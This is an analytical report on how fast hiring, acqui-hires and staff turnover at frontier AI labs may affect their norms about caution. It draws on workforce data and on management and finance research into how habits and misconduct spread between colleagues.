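# How Mass Hiring and Acqui-hires Change Norms about Caution at AI Labs

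## Norms about caution and how outsiders enter an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Three of the best known, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as small groups whose members thought that machines might one day match people at almost any mental task, and that such machines could do enormous harm as well as good. All three have since grown much larger. They and competitors such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon recruit from big technology firms, finance and each other, and some have hired whole startup teams at once. Critics of this growth argue that hires from ordinary technology companies gradually weaken the founders' caution. A less common argument is that a close group of like-minded founders has blind spots that outsiders are most likely to notice.

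Both arguments concern norms, which *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) describes as the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies. A caution norm is a shared, often unwritten expectation about when risk justifies delaying, limiting or stopping work, and who bears the burden of proof.

### What a caution norm looks like

Expectations can't be seen directly, so the practical way to find them is to watch what people do when caution has a downside. Can an engineer hold up a release, or only a director? If two people disagree about whether a model is safe, does the burden of proof fall on the one who wants to ship it or the one who doubts it? Do people lose standing for raising concerns? If a test is still running on launch day, does the lab postpone the launch?

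The burden of proof is the easiest of these norms to find in writing. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) commits the company to acting as though making AI safe might be close to unsolvable until it has enough evidence to the contrary. Daniela Amodei, its president, applied similar reasoning to a particular model in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026). Customers wanted the model, but the company worried that it could be used in cyberattacks, and Amodei said it would be irresponsible to release it before Anthropic was confident that the necessary patching was finished. Both statements come from the company, and they show which side its leaders think should bear the burden of proof, but not what happens when someone junior disagrees in a meeting.

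Delays are better evidence, because they cost money. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months, had real commercial consequences and "set the culture of the company". He and the company have given somewhat different reasons for it. Amodei mentioned doubts about the model's safety properties and a reluctance to set off a race. In the 2023 document, Anthropic said that it chose to use the model for safety research first, and that it released Claude later because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. These reasons imply different norms. A lab that holds back only to avoid starting a race can release its model once a competitor has started one, even if a rule against releasing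 what it does not yet understand would still forbid it.

The consequences of objecting are much harder to document. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic for a 2026 account carried by To Vima. They describe a November 2019 email in which Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, told its board that Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". This may have been only a matter of courtesy between feuding executives, and the quoted words do not concern safety. Still, a colleague who heard of the promise could reasonably have concluded that people who objected to a project could face consequences.

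A lab's caution norms are distinct from its written safety policy and from its staff's private beliefs about AI risk. In a hypothetical case, a lab's policy requires a test, before every release, of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. On launch day the test is three-quarters done and has found nothing alarming. Everyone in the room privately thinks that AI might one day cause a catastrophe. The launch manager asks whether anybody has found a problem, nobody has, and the lab releases the model with a note that the remaining results will follow. Neither the policy nor anyone's beliefs have changed, but the people in that room have learned that an unfinished test counts as a pass, and the next team will plan its schedule accordingly.

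On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, and said it expected "in the long term" to create formal processes for keeping technologies private on safety grounds. Until those processes existed, anyone who wanted to withhold a result had only habit and argument to rely on. Wording is also a poor guide to conduct. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website on the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the launch announcement now on the company's site lacks the word "safely". The two texts cannot show whether the lab's decisions changed as well.

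Feldman (1984), a management scholar writing about groups in general, argued that norms develop through explicit statements by supervisors or co-workers, critical events in a group's history, primacy (the first pattern to appear tends to stick) and behavior that people carry over from past situations. The labs' leaders make many explicit statements. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that, at Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, Dario Amodei described an obsession with safety as part of the company's DNA from the start. The Claude delay was a critical event if it had the effect Amodei credits it with.

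Feldman also argued that groups enforce norms only about things that matter to them, such as their survival or their central values. This theory was not about AI labs, but it suggests one reason to expect strain over caution. A research group without customers can treat a delay as an expression of its values. Once the group depends on revenue, its survival also depends partly on shipping on time, even if it never hires anyone else.

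Something like this may have happened across the industry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The LessWrong post *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes AI companies as fairly cautious about releases until then. On this account, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product, and Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. If that is right, competition can undo a caution norm within months without any change in staff, and an argument that new hires caused a later change would first have to address that explanation.

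### What the founders believed

A lab's founding cohort is the people who joined in its first years and set its early norms. Some of their beliefs are on record, mostly in their own words and in journalism.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do practically any mental task a person can) and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often raise the risks of AGI with job applicants to "see how they react to it", since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He was looking for people who were comfortable with speculative ideas, not necessarily cautious ones. He thought there was a 70 percent chance of solving, by 2028, the problem of making such systems behave as intended, but he also co-wrote a DeepMind paper, which Fortune (2025) reported on, acknowledging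 that AGI might do severe harm. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis saw himself as a pure scientist and hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, while Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google, which bought the company in 2014, for an ethics and safety board.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly. In response, the founders relied on openness, strongly encouraging researchers to publish and promising to share any patents with the world. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman also argued for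 dealing with AGI's safety and policy risks before anyone creates it.

Hagey and Jin describe an argument about disclosure in early 2016, a few months before Dario Amodei joined OpenAI, in the San Francisco house he shared with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Brockman thought AI's makers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Both assumed the technology would be powerful, but they disagreed about whether disclosure was responsible or hazardous. In a chapter called *Gods and Demons*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Amodei and the later founders of Anthropic fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives over how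 seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. Hagey and Jin also describe rivalry over power and credit.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group stood out for believing that models would keep improving almost without end as developers added computing power, but that this alone would not give the models good values, so safety needed separate work. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

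Even the members of this group differed in their approaches and motives. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei described a small set of people "highly aligned" around one vision. Her brother added that each had their own guesses about which path within that vision made sense, with some drawn to studying the insides of models and others to policy. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, said, perhaps half in jest, in a conversation that Anthropic recorded that he had grown bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

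Whatever agreement there was came partly from selection, since the colleagues who saw things differently had stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI had never had a single founders' norm for newcomers to dilute. New arrivals there could change the lab's behavior without bringing in anything new, by strengthening one existing camp against another.

### Five routes in

Outsiders reach a lab by five routes, which differ in whether people come with colleagues and in whether they bring their own manager.

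| Route | What happens | Alone or with colleagues | Manager on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hire | The lab recruits one person from a university, a technology firm, a bank or elsewhere | Alone | Someone already at the lab |
| Lateral move | One person leaves a rival AI lab | Alone, though former colleagues may have gone ahead | Someone already at the lab |
| Lift-out | The lab hires several colleagues together from one employer, with no purchase or license | With part of a working team | Their own, if the team's leader moves too |
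| Acqui-hire | The lab buys a company mainly to employ its staff | With most or all of the company | Usually their own, at least at first |
| License-and-hire deal, or reverse acqui-hire | A large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders and key staff without buying the company | With a chosen part of the company, while the rest stay behind | Usually their own, since the leaders are among the hires |

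The manager matters because newcomers take on the norms of the organization they join, a process called socialization, and much of this presumably happens through whoever reviews their work. Someone who joins alone, under a manager who has been at the lab for years, has to ask how much testing is enough. When a team of thirty arrives with its founder, it already has its own answer, and the founder, who is best placed to correct it, is also new to the lab.

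Anthropic's founding suggests how much a group can bring with it. It resembled a lift-out, although nobody hired the seven founders. In the Stanford interview, Daniela Amodei recalled that she and her brother had managed all the other co-founders at OpenAI, and that the group therefore already knew how to give each other feedback and work together. A group with such habits could bring caution into a new workplace as easily as haste.

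The routes also differ in how much the lab and the recruit choose each other. Legg's question about AGI screens applicants one at a time. Anthropic also makes some use of the applicant's choice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reported that Dario Amodei asks recruits to explain their decision to the companies they rejected, which has the side effect of making each recruit put a reason for joining into words. The employees of a startup that a lab buys have made no comparable choice, because they applied to the startup rather than the lab.

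Individual and group hiring can be hard to tell apart in practice. If forty people leave one company for the same lab over a year, each through an ordinary interview, they will be recorded as forty individual hires, yet they may know each other, sit together and share a view of how to launch a product. Questions about norms are therefore better studied by newcomer cohort, meaning people who join within the same short period, often from similar employers.

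### Four ways an intake could change a norm

Mass hiring or an acqui-hire can affect a lab's norms about caution through what the newcomers bring, how many arrive and how fast, the authority they receive, and who leaves.

Newcomers bring what Feldman calls carry-over behavior, which can make a lab more or less cautious. An engineer from consumer software may be used to releasing early and fixing problems later, while one from aviation or banking may expect a formal sign-off that the lab never had. Hao describes an influx in 2021 and 2022 that clearly brought more worry. Online forums on AI safety and effective altruism encouraged their members to take jobs at the major labs, especially those that seemed to need watchdogs, and the new arrivals added to Anthropic's staff and replenished the safety camp at OpenAI.

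The number of recruits and the pace of hiring could change a lab's norms even if the newcomers brought no habits of their own. Recruits who outnumber existing staff ten to one learn the norm mostly from each other, rather than from experienced colleagues as a single recruit among ten of them would. Dario Amodei seems to think that absorbing people takes effort, since *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he says he spends up to 40 percent of his time on company culture. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that growth, to more than 5,000 staff, has sometimes made it hard for Anthropic to preserve its early careful culture. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision. These five accounts are useful, but they can't separate the effect of growth from that of commercial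 pressure, which rose over the same years.

One new hire with authority can affect a lab's norms about caution more than many hires without it. A new head of product who sets launch dates in effect decides whether to launch before testing is finished, while a large group of new sales staff may never attend a release meeting. Acqui-hires and license-and-hire deals are the most likely to bring in both people and authority, because a startup's leader seldom agrees to take a junior role.

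Departures can change a norm even without newcomers. This can happen through selective attrition, in which the people who leave disproportionately share a particular view. By Hao's account, the departures from OpenAI in late 2020 included several of the people most worried about catastrophe, and those who remained had fewer colleagues to answer to on the subject. An influx of new staff might cause such departures, if existing employees dislike the new priorities or managers, or it might merely happen at the same time. Distinguishing causation from coincidence requires knowing why people left, and those who resign in protest are probably much more likely to explain themselves to a reporter than those who leave for a better salary.

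## Where new staff came from and in what numbers

AI labs publish little about where their employees worked before. Most of the public figures come from journalists, recruiters and data firms that count profiles on LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs. Headcounts are more reliable, at least for Anthropic, which had to disclose its own before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### How fast the labs grew

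EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration filing, which puts its staff at roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. This is consistent with Nolan's report that November of more than 5,000 employees. At most 18 percent of the September staff had therefore been there before 2025, and the share must be lower because some of the 940 have surely left.

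The only figures for the early years come from press reports. The Information, a technology news site, reported, probably in late 2023, that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Those 85 are roughly the people who could have worked at Anthropic when it delayed Claude in 2022. Even if all of them had stayed, they would make up less than 2 percent of the staff in September 2026, and the rest would know of the delay only secondhand.

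OpenAI has made no comparable disclosure. It had roughly 3,000 employees in autumn 2025. A recruiting guide, *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), cites CNBC for a later figure of 4,500 and a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026.

### Former employers

The best-known figure on where staff came from is for former Meta employees at OpenAI. The Information found about 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had previously worked for Meta, or about 20 percent of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff. The count probably dates from autumn 2025, since the article mentions that ChatGPT had been out for three years. One employee said the group had its own channel on OpenAI's internal Slack. No newer count seems to exist, and the share may have changed considerably since. If OpenAI had grown to 4,500 staff with the same number of former Meta employees, their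 share would have fallen to 14 percent.

A more detailed study of Anthropic covers only its engineers. The talent lead at the firm Fonzi AI, who goes by Seb, collected the 5,306 LinkedIn profiles that named Anthropic as current employer and kept the 1,680 with engineering jobs. Two summaries describe the results, which run to June 2026. According to *Anthropic's Talent Profile*, by SuanNi, 405 of the engineers had worked at Google, 273 at Meta, 197 at Amazon, 171 at Microsoft, 124 at the payments company Stripe and 87 at Apple. Half had worked at one or more of the FAANG companies (Facebook, now Meta, plus Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google).

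Rival labs supplied far fewer. Machine Heart's summary, *Anthropic's Hiring Secret*, puts the number of engineers from OpenAI and DeepMind at about 94 combined, under 6 percent of the total. It also ranks both labs among the six largest sources, which can't be right if SuanNi's numbers are, because two labs that supplied 94 people between them can't both have supplied more than Apple's 87. Such mistakes are a reason to treat the details of a secondhand study with some care, but they don't change the main finding that most of Anthropic's engineers came from large technology companies and only a small minority from rival labs.

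Machine Heart puts these engineers' median experience before Anthropic at 12.2 years, and only 50 of the 1,680 had less than three. Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular field. If people carry habits from one workplace to the next, as Feldman argued, a typical engineer at Anthropic has had more than a decade to acquire them elsewhere. Few of those years were spent training AI models. About 40 percent of the engineers listed a background in infrastructure, the systems that keep large services running, and 3.3 percent listed reinforcement learning, a common method of training models by rewarding good outputs.

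Recruits from finance are harder to find in the data. Of the 172 engineers in Seb's study with less than six years of experience, 9 percent, about 15 people, had moved from trading firms and hedge funds such as Jane Street, Two Sigma and Citadel. Another 6 percent, about ten people, had held fellowships in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The number from trading firms could be somewhat higher, because half of the 172 had done prestigious internships, some of them at such firms. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for more experienced engineers, for banks, or for any other lab. Individual hires may suggest that the labs have filled up with people from finance, but there is very little data to support that idea.

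Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* that only 29 percent of Anthropic's staff worked in engineering in June 2026, with 36 percent in sales and marketing and 35 percent in finance and operations. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, examined six labs for its *State of Talent Report* (2026) and found that their mix of jobs had come to resemble that of big technology companies, but with a larger share of staff in recruiting, finance and law. There is no public count of where the sales, finance and legal staff worked before, although some of them negotiate the launch dates that a cautious engineer might want to move.

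Senior hires are better known, but only as individual cases. CRN's *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) includes Eric Boyd, who became Anthropic's head of infrastructure after 17 years at Microsoft, where he oversaw more than 1,500 people. None of the five came directly from a bank or a trading firm. A table of former employers would not show Boyd's seniority or length of service, since it would count him the same as an engineer who had spent one summer at Microsoft.

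### How profile counts go wrong

Researchers make counts like these by collecting every public profile that names a company as the current employer, sorting the people by job title and tallying the earlier employers they list. Each step introduces errors, some of which raise the counts while others lower them.

Counting profiles misses employees who have none or take months to update theirs. The Information divided its 630 LinkedIn profiles by OpenAI's total staff, including those without profiles, so the true share of former Meta employees could be above 20 percent. But profiles that are out of date, false, or owned by contractors can also make a count too high. Revelio Labs estimated that Anthropic had 1,341 employees at the end of 2024, about 43 percent more than the 940 in the company's filing. It also lists 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa with a median salary of $14,000,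 at least some of whom are probably contractors or people who named the wrong company.

Estimates for mid-2026 vary just as widely. TrueUp, which tracks technology companies and their hiring, shows 4,000 Anthropic employees, and Revelio Labs shows 4,747. Seb's mid-2026 count of 5,306 profiles matches the total that Anthropic reported for the end of September, after another summer of rapid hiring, so it probably included a fair number of people who did not work there.

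About 80 percent of the engineers in Seb's study had the title "Member of Technical Staff" regardless of seniority, which makes it hard to tell junior programmers from senior researchers by title.

SuanNi's list of past employers counts some people more than once, because one person can appear under several companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together account for 962 entries, but only half of the 1,680 engineers, about 840 people, had worked at any FAANG company. At least 120 or so of those entries must therefore be repeats, so adding them up would overstate how many staff came from big technology firms.

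A company's name is also only a rough guide to the work someone did there. "Meta" covers both advertising product builders and AI researchers, who may have learned quite different ideas about when a system is ready to release. SignalFire had to leave Meta's AI group out of its comparison of labs because LinkedIn does not list it separately. "Google" has the same problem, since the company had its own AI researchers outside DeepMind for years.

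Errors of this size matter a lot for a single percentage, such as the 20 percent at OpenAI, but less for a gap as wide as the one between the 405 former Google employees and the 94 from OpenAI and DeepMind, unless many of the former Google staff were AI researchers. Knowing someone's previous employer also doesn't explain why they took the new job, which is a separate question about the later hires at Anthropic.

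### Why median tenure falls when nobody leaves

Machine Heart reports that Anthropic's engineers had a median tenure of 10 months as of mid-2026 and that 53 percent of them had joined in the previous year. On November 19, 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median for the whole company at roughly nine months. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), he derived that figure from the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not disclosed its median tenure.

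Rapid hiring alone can produce a median tenure of nine months, even if nobody leaves. Suppose a lab has 100 employees who joined at an even pace over the past four years, so that the median tenure is two years. Over the next 12 months it hires 300 more, again at an even pace, and nobody leaves. Of its 400 employees, 200 arrived in the last eight months, so the median tenure has fallen from two years to eight months.

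The median tenure at any company can't exceed the time since it had half its present staff, because no more than half of today's employees can have been there longer than that. Departures can only lower the median. If Anthropic's growth from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months was steady, its headcount doubled about every eight and a half months. Revelio Labs' quarterly estimates imply that Anthropic reached half its September 2026 size about 11 months earlier. Kedrosky's nine months lies between the two, so it adds very little to what the headcounts already showed.

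Median tenure also cannot distinguish growth from turnover, so one needs to know how many people left. A second lab could lose and replace 300 of its 400 employees in a year. Its median tenure would also be eight months, and newcomers would outnumber veterans three to one, as in the first lab. The effect on a caution norm might be very different, however, because the 300 people who left the second lab took their view of what counts as careful with them.

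### Who stays and who moves between labs

The usual source on retention is SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), also built on LinkedIn data. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gives the report's retention rates for four companies. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry level tech jobs* (2025) defines the retention rate as the share of recruits still at the company at the end of their second year. SignalFire's 2026 edition does not update the rates for individual labs.

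More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, and may undercount the rest.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki, August 2026) |
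|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given |

Anthropic and DeepMind have almost the same retention rate but very different ratios of arrivals to departures. Timing may explain part of this, since several prominent researchers left DeepMind in the summer of 2026, after SignalFire's figures came out. But the ratio also depends heavily on growth, even when labs lose the same share of their staff. If two labs each lose 5 percent in a year, a lab of 1,000 people that loses 50 and hires 1,100 has 22 arrivals per departure, while a lab of 6,000 that loses 300 and hires 600 has two.

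Anyone who had completed two years at Anthropic by May 2025 must have joined by about spring 2023, when the company had at most a few hundred employees. Its 80 percent figure therefore covers people who chose a small lab with a reputation for worrying about AI. It does not yet cover the thousands who arrived in 2025 and 2026.

SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and Seb's study suggests that the totals were modest compared with hiring from Google and Meta. According to Zeki's later data, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI.

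Some new hires moved with people they knew. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, built a startup team of about 60 people, about 20 of whom came from OpenAI. Profile counts record each of these as an individual move.

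## What people carry over from a former employer

How many of a lab's staff came from each former employer matters to its caution norms only if people bring something of the old workplace with them and keep it. Feldman thought they did. Other researchers have since tested the idea on insurance staff, executives, college presidents, financial advisers and bankers. None studied AI labs, and their evidence ranges from fairly strong on misconduct to very shaky on the culture of finance.

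### Old habits in a new job

Managers at a large American insurer paid extra for recruits from competing insurers, then found that these recruits did worse than others. *Unpacking Prior Experience* (Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard, 2008) tested a possible reason with records from the company's two call centers. One manager told the researchers about a claims adjuster who had come from another insurer. When a customer complained about a late appraiser, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the adjuster should have called the appraiser personally and been angry about the delay.

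Dokko and colleagues also point out that insurers commonly expect adjusters to haggle over settlements, which is the wrong habit at a company that charges more and competes on service. Haggling is a way of being careful with the insurer's money, so a habit from an old job can be too careful for the new one as well as too careless.

The researchers coded more than 7,200 entries from application forms and résumés. They had complete data on 771 applicants, of whom the insurer hired 197, nearly all as adjusters. Each employee had two ratings. One averaged scores for 11 areas of knowledge and skill on a five-point scale. The other was the annual performance review, which used a six-point scale and determined raises. With both ratings, the researchers could distinguish what employees were able to do from how well the company thought they did it.

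Overall, experience in the same occupation at other companies had no clear relationship with performance, because two effects canceled out. Recruits with more of this experience were more skilled, which improved their reviews. But among employees with equal skill ratings, those with more experience elsewhere got slightly worse reviews. The coefficients imply that someone with ten years in the same occupation elsewhere would score about 0.14 points lower than an equally skilled person with one year, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much reviews varied between employees).

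The penalty also seemed to last. Dokko and colleagues expected it to shrink as employees absorbed the company's ways, but they found no reliable sign of this among people who had been there for four years on average. The advantage in skill, however, did fade. Socialization may work better in other firms. Years spent in unrelated occupations carried no penalty. If software is similar, old habits should be strongest in people who do the same job at the lab as before, such as Anthropic's many infrastructure engineers, and weakest in those who have changed fields.

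Dokko and colleagues inferred these habits from what remained after they accounted for skill, rather than observing them directly. Neither frequent job changes nor higher expectations of well-paid staff explained the penalty. It was smaller for employees whose supervisors called them adaptable and for those who felt they fit the company's culture, as one would expect if habits were responsible. This is decent evidence, from a single employer, that people bring more than skill to a new job, but weaker evidence about what else they bring.

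### Managers who arrive with a strategy

An executive can apply old habits to a whole company, not just to individual claims as an adjuster does. An 18-year study of the semiconductor industry found that when top managers moved between firms, their earlier exposure to other products and strategies was reflected in the markets their new firms later entered. The effect was stronger for managers who came from research and engineering, had reported to the chief executive at their old firm, or had long experience in the industry. It was also stronger when the top team they joined was small or had short tenures, as leadership teams at young companies usually do.

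In *Executive migration and institutional change*, Kraatz and Moore (2002) found that a new president could affect an American liberal arts college's norms as well as the programs it offered. During the 1970s and 1980s, some of these colleges adopted professional programs, which were controversial, presumably because they raised the question of what a liberal arts college was for. Colleges were more likely to adopt them if their president had recently come from a college that already had such programs, or from a lower-status college.

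The executives may not have caused these changes, since boards often choose executives to make changes the board already wants. A chip company that wants to make memory chips will look for someone who has made them before. Trustees who have already decided to offer a business degree may pick a president who has run a business program. The correlation between a leader's background and the change would look the same whether the leader initiated the change or only carried it out. Likewise, when an AI lab hires a head of product from a consumer software company, the lab's norm may have already changed by the time somebody wrote the job description.

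### How misconduct spread through merged branches

Stratton Oakmont was an American brokerage firm with a reputation for fraud. After regulators expelled it from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and some of their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, imposes extra requirements on any firm that employs many people from firms it has disciplined. The working-paper version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) recounts this history as background.

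The story doesn't prove that the newcomers corrupted anyone. Dishonest people may seek out dishonest workplaces, which Gerken calls the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious*. Colleagues also have the same bonus scheme and lax or strict supervisors, so they might behave alike without influencing each other. To isolate influence, a researcher needs to study people who get new colleagues without choosing them.

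*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses mergers to test whether financial advisers commit more misconduct after gaining colleagues with a record of it. The paper explains its method with an imaginary merger between two firms that both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. The purchased firm's Atlanta advisers have a record of misconduct, and no one else at either firm does. After the merger, the two firms' branches in each city combine. The buyer's original advisers in both cities now have new colleagues, but only those in Atlanta have new colleagues with a bad record. The researchers then check whether the buyer's original Atlanta advisers commit more misconduct over the next three years than its original Boston advisers.

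Three features of the comparison support a causal reading. Headquarters agreed to the merger, so advisers in Atlanta didn't pick their new colleagues. Both groups work for the same company, so its pay scheme, compliance department and reasons for merging can't explain a difference between them. The researchers also counted the new colleagues' misconduct only before the merger and the original advisers' misconduct only after it, so the original advisers can't have caused the record that seems to have influenced them.

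*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) covers 483 mergers of financial advisory firms between 1999 and 2011. It defines misconduct as a customer complaint that led to a settlement of at least $10,000 or a defeat in arbitration. Typical complaints concern unsuitable investments, trades without permission, or excessive trading to earn commissions. Advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The absolute increase was small. The working paper reports that 1.8 percent of advisers in the merged firms committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, and 37 percent of that is about two-thirds of a percentage point. Even so, Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case led to an average of 0.59 further cases through the influence of coworkers.

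In the working paper, Dimmock and colleagues tested the result in several ways. They assigned advisers to random branches of their merged firms 5,000 times, and the true effect was more than seven standard deviations above the average effect in these random assignments. Leaving out supervisors made almost no difference, so bad bosses don't seem to explain the result. It also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. Poor controls at the buyer's branches seem an unlikely explanation too, because they should mainly have affected advisers from the purchased firm, who usually moved into those branches, and the effect was about as large among the buyer's own staff. The result still depends on the assumption that firms don't choose merger partners because of traits of particular branches that also predict fraud, which seems reasonable.

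The finding suggests that when an AI lab buys a startup, the startup's team and the lab's employees can influence each other. Relative size probably matters, since the working paper found some evidence, short of the usual standard for statistical significance, that the larger branch had more influence on the smaller one. If so, a startup team of 20 that joins a lab of 5,000 would have little effect on the whole lab but might have a large effect on a group of ten that it joins.

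The finding is harder to apply to caution itself. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from colleagues how to cheat and how seldom anyone gets caught, or may adopt the branch's norms, including indirect ones such as fierce competition or a lack of respect for clients. Only the second explanation resembles a change in norms about caution. The effect was stronger between colleagues of similar age or the same ethnicity, which fits both explanations, because people may learn tricks as well as attitudes from those they get along with. Lab staff who accept an unfinished safety test also may not think they are doing anything wrong, whereas advisers who trade without permission are breaking a rule they know about.

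Dimmock and Gerken add that coworkers learn bad behavior more easily than good. If that also held for caution, mixing careful and careless people would do more harm than good. But their article gives no figure for how much honest colleagues improve dishonest ones, so this claim has much less support than the 37 percent figure. Other work supports the broader idea that misconduct spreads. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) still lists coworkers' influence among the main causes of advisers' misconduct, alongside personal traits and firm effects, and PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes a similar result for the police.

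### Bankers and coin tosses

Only a small minority of financial advisers cheat their clients, but a broader accusation is that finance as a whole has a dishonest culture. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this claim on 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for an average of 11.5 years.

Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, but the bank's employees were paid only if they earned at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. No one could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a group that reported many more than 50 percent wins almost certainly included some liars.

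Before the tosses, Cohn and colleagues randomly assigned the employees to answer questions either about their jobs or about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched. The 67 people asked about unrelated matters reported 51.6 percent wins, close to what honest people would report. The 61 asked about their jobs reported 58.2 percent, which implies that about a quarter of them cheated. The researchers found no such effect among 133 employees from other industries who answered questions about their own jobs, or among 222 students who answered questions about banking. They concluded that the prevailing culture in banking weakened the norm of honesty.

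Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that in the same experiment, employees from other industries reported 59.8 percent wins without a reminder of their jobs, and students reported 57.9 percent. The bankers who hadn't been reminded of their jobs were the only honest group. This could mean that banking made them cheat, or that bankers are unusually honest people who sink to everyone else's level at work. Collins believes neither and thinks the result is noise. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, also argued that the data allow a different interpretation.

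*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) reports a repeat of the task with 1,282 people, including 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Bankers in both places cheated a little, but those reminded of their jobs did not cheat significantly more than the others. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers knew of similar research and might have guessed the study's purpose. The rest still averaged 5.3 wins out of ten with the reminder and 5.2 without it.

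The new experiment had problems too. In the Middle East, a word puzzle meant to check that the reminder had worked showed no sign that it had, possibly because of local English, since many people completed a fragment meant to yield "broker" as "cooker". The choice of banks was a bigger problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks that feared an embarrassing result could refuse. In a reply that Collins quotes, Cohn and colleagues argued that commercial banks may have a different culture from banks that also trade and manage assets, so the new results couldn't settle whether their own findings applied elsewhere.

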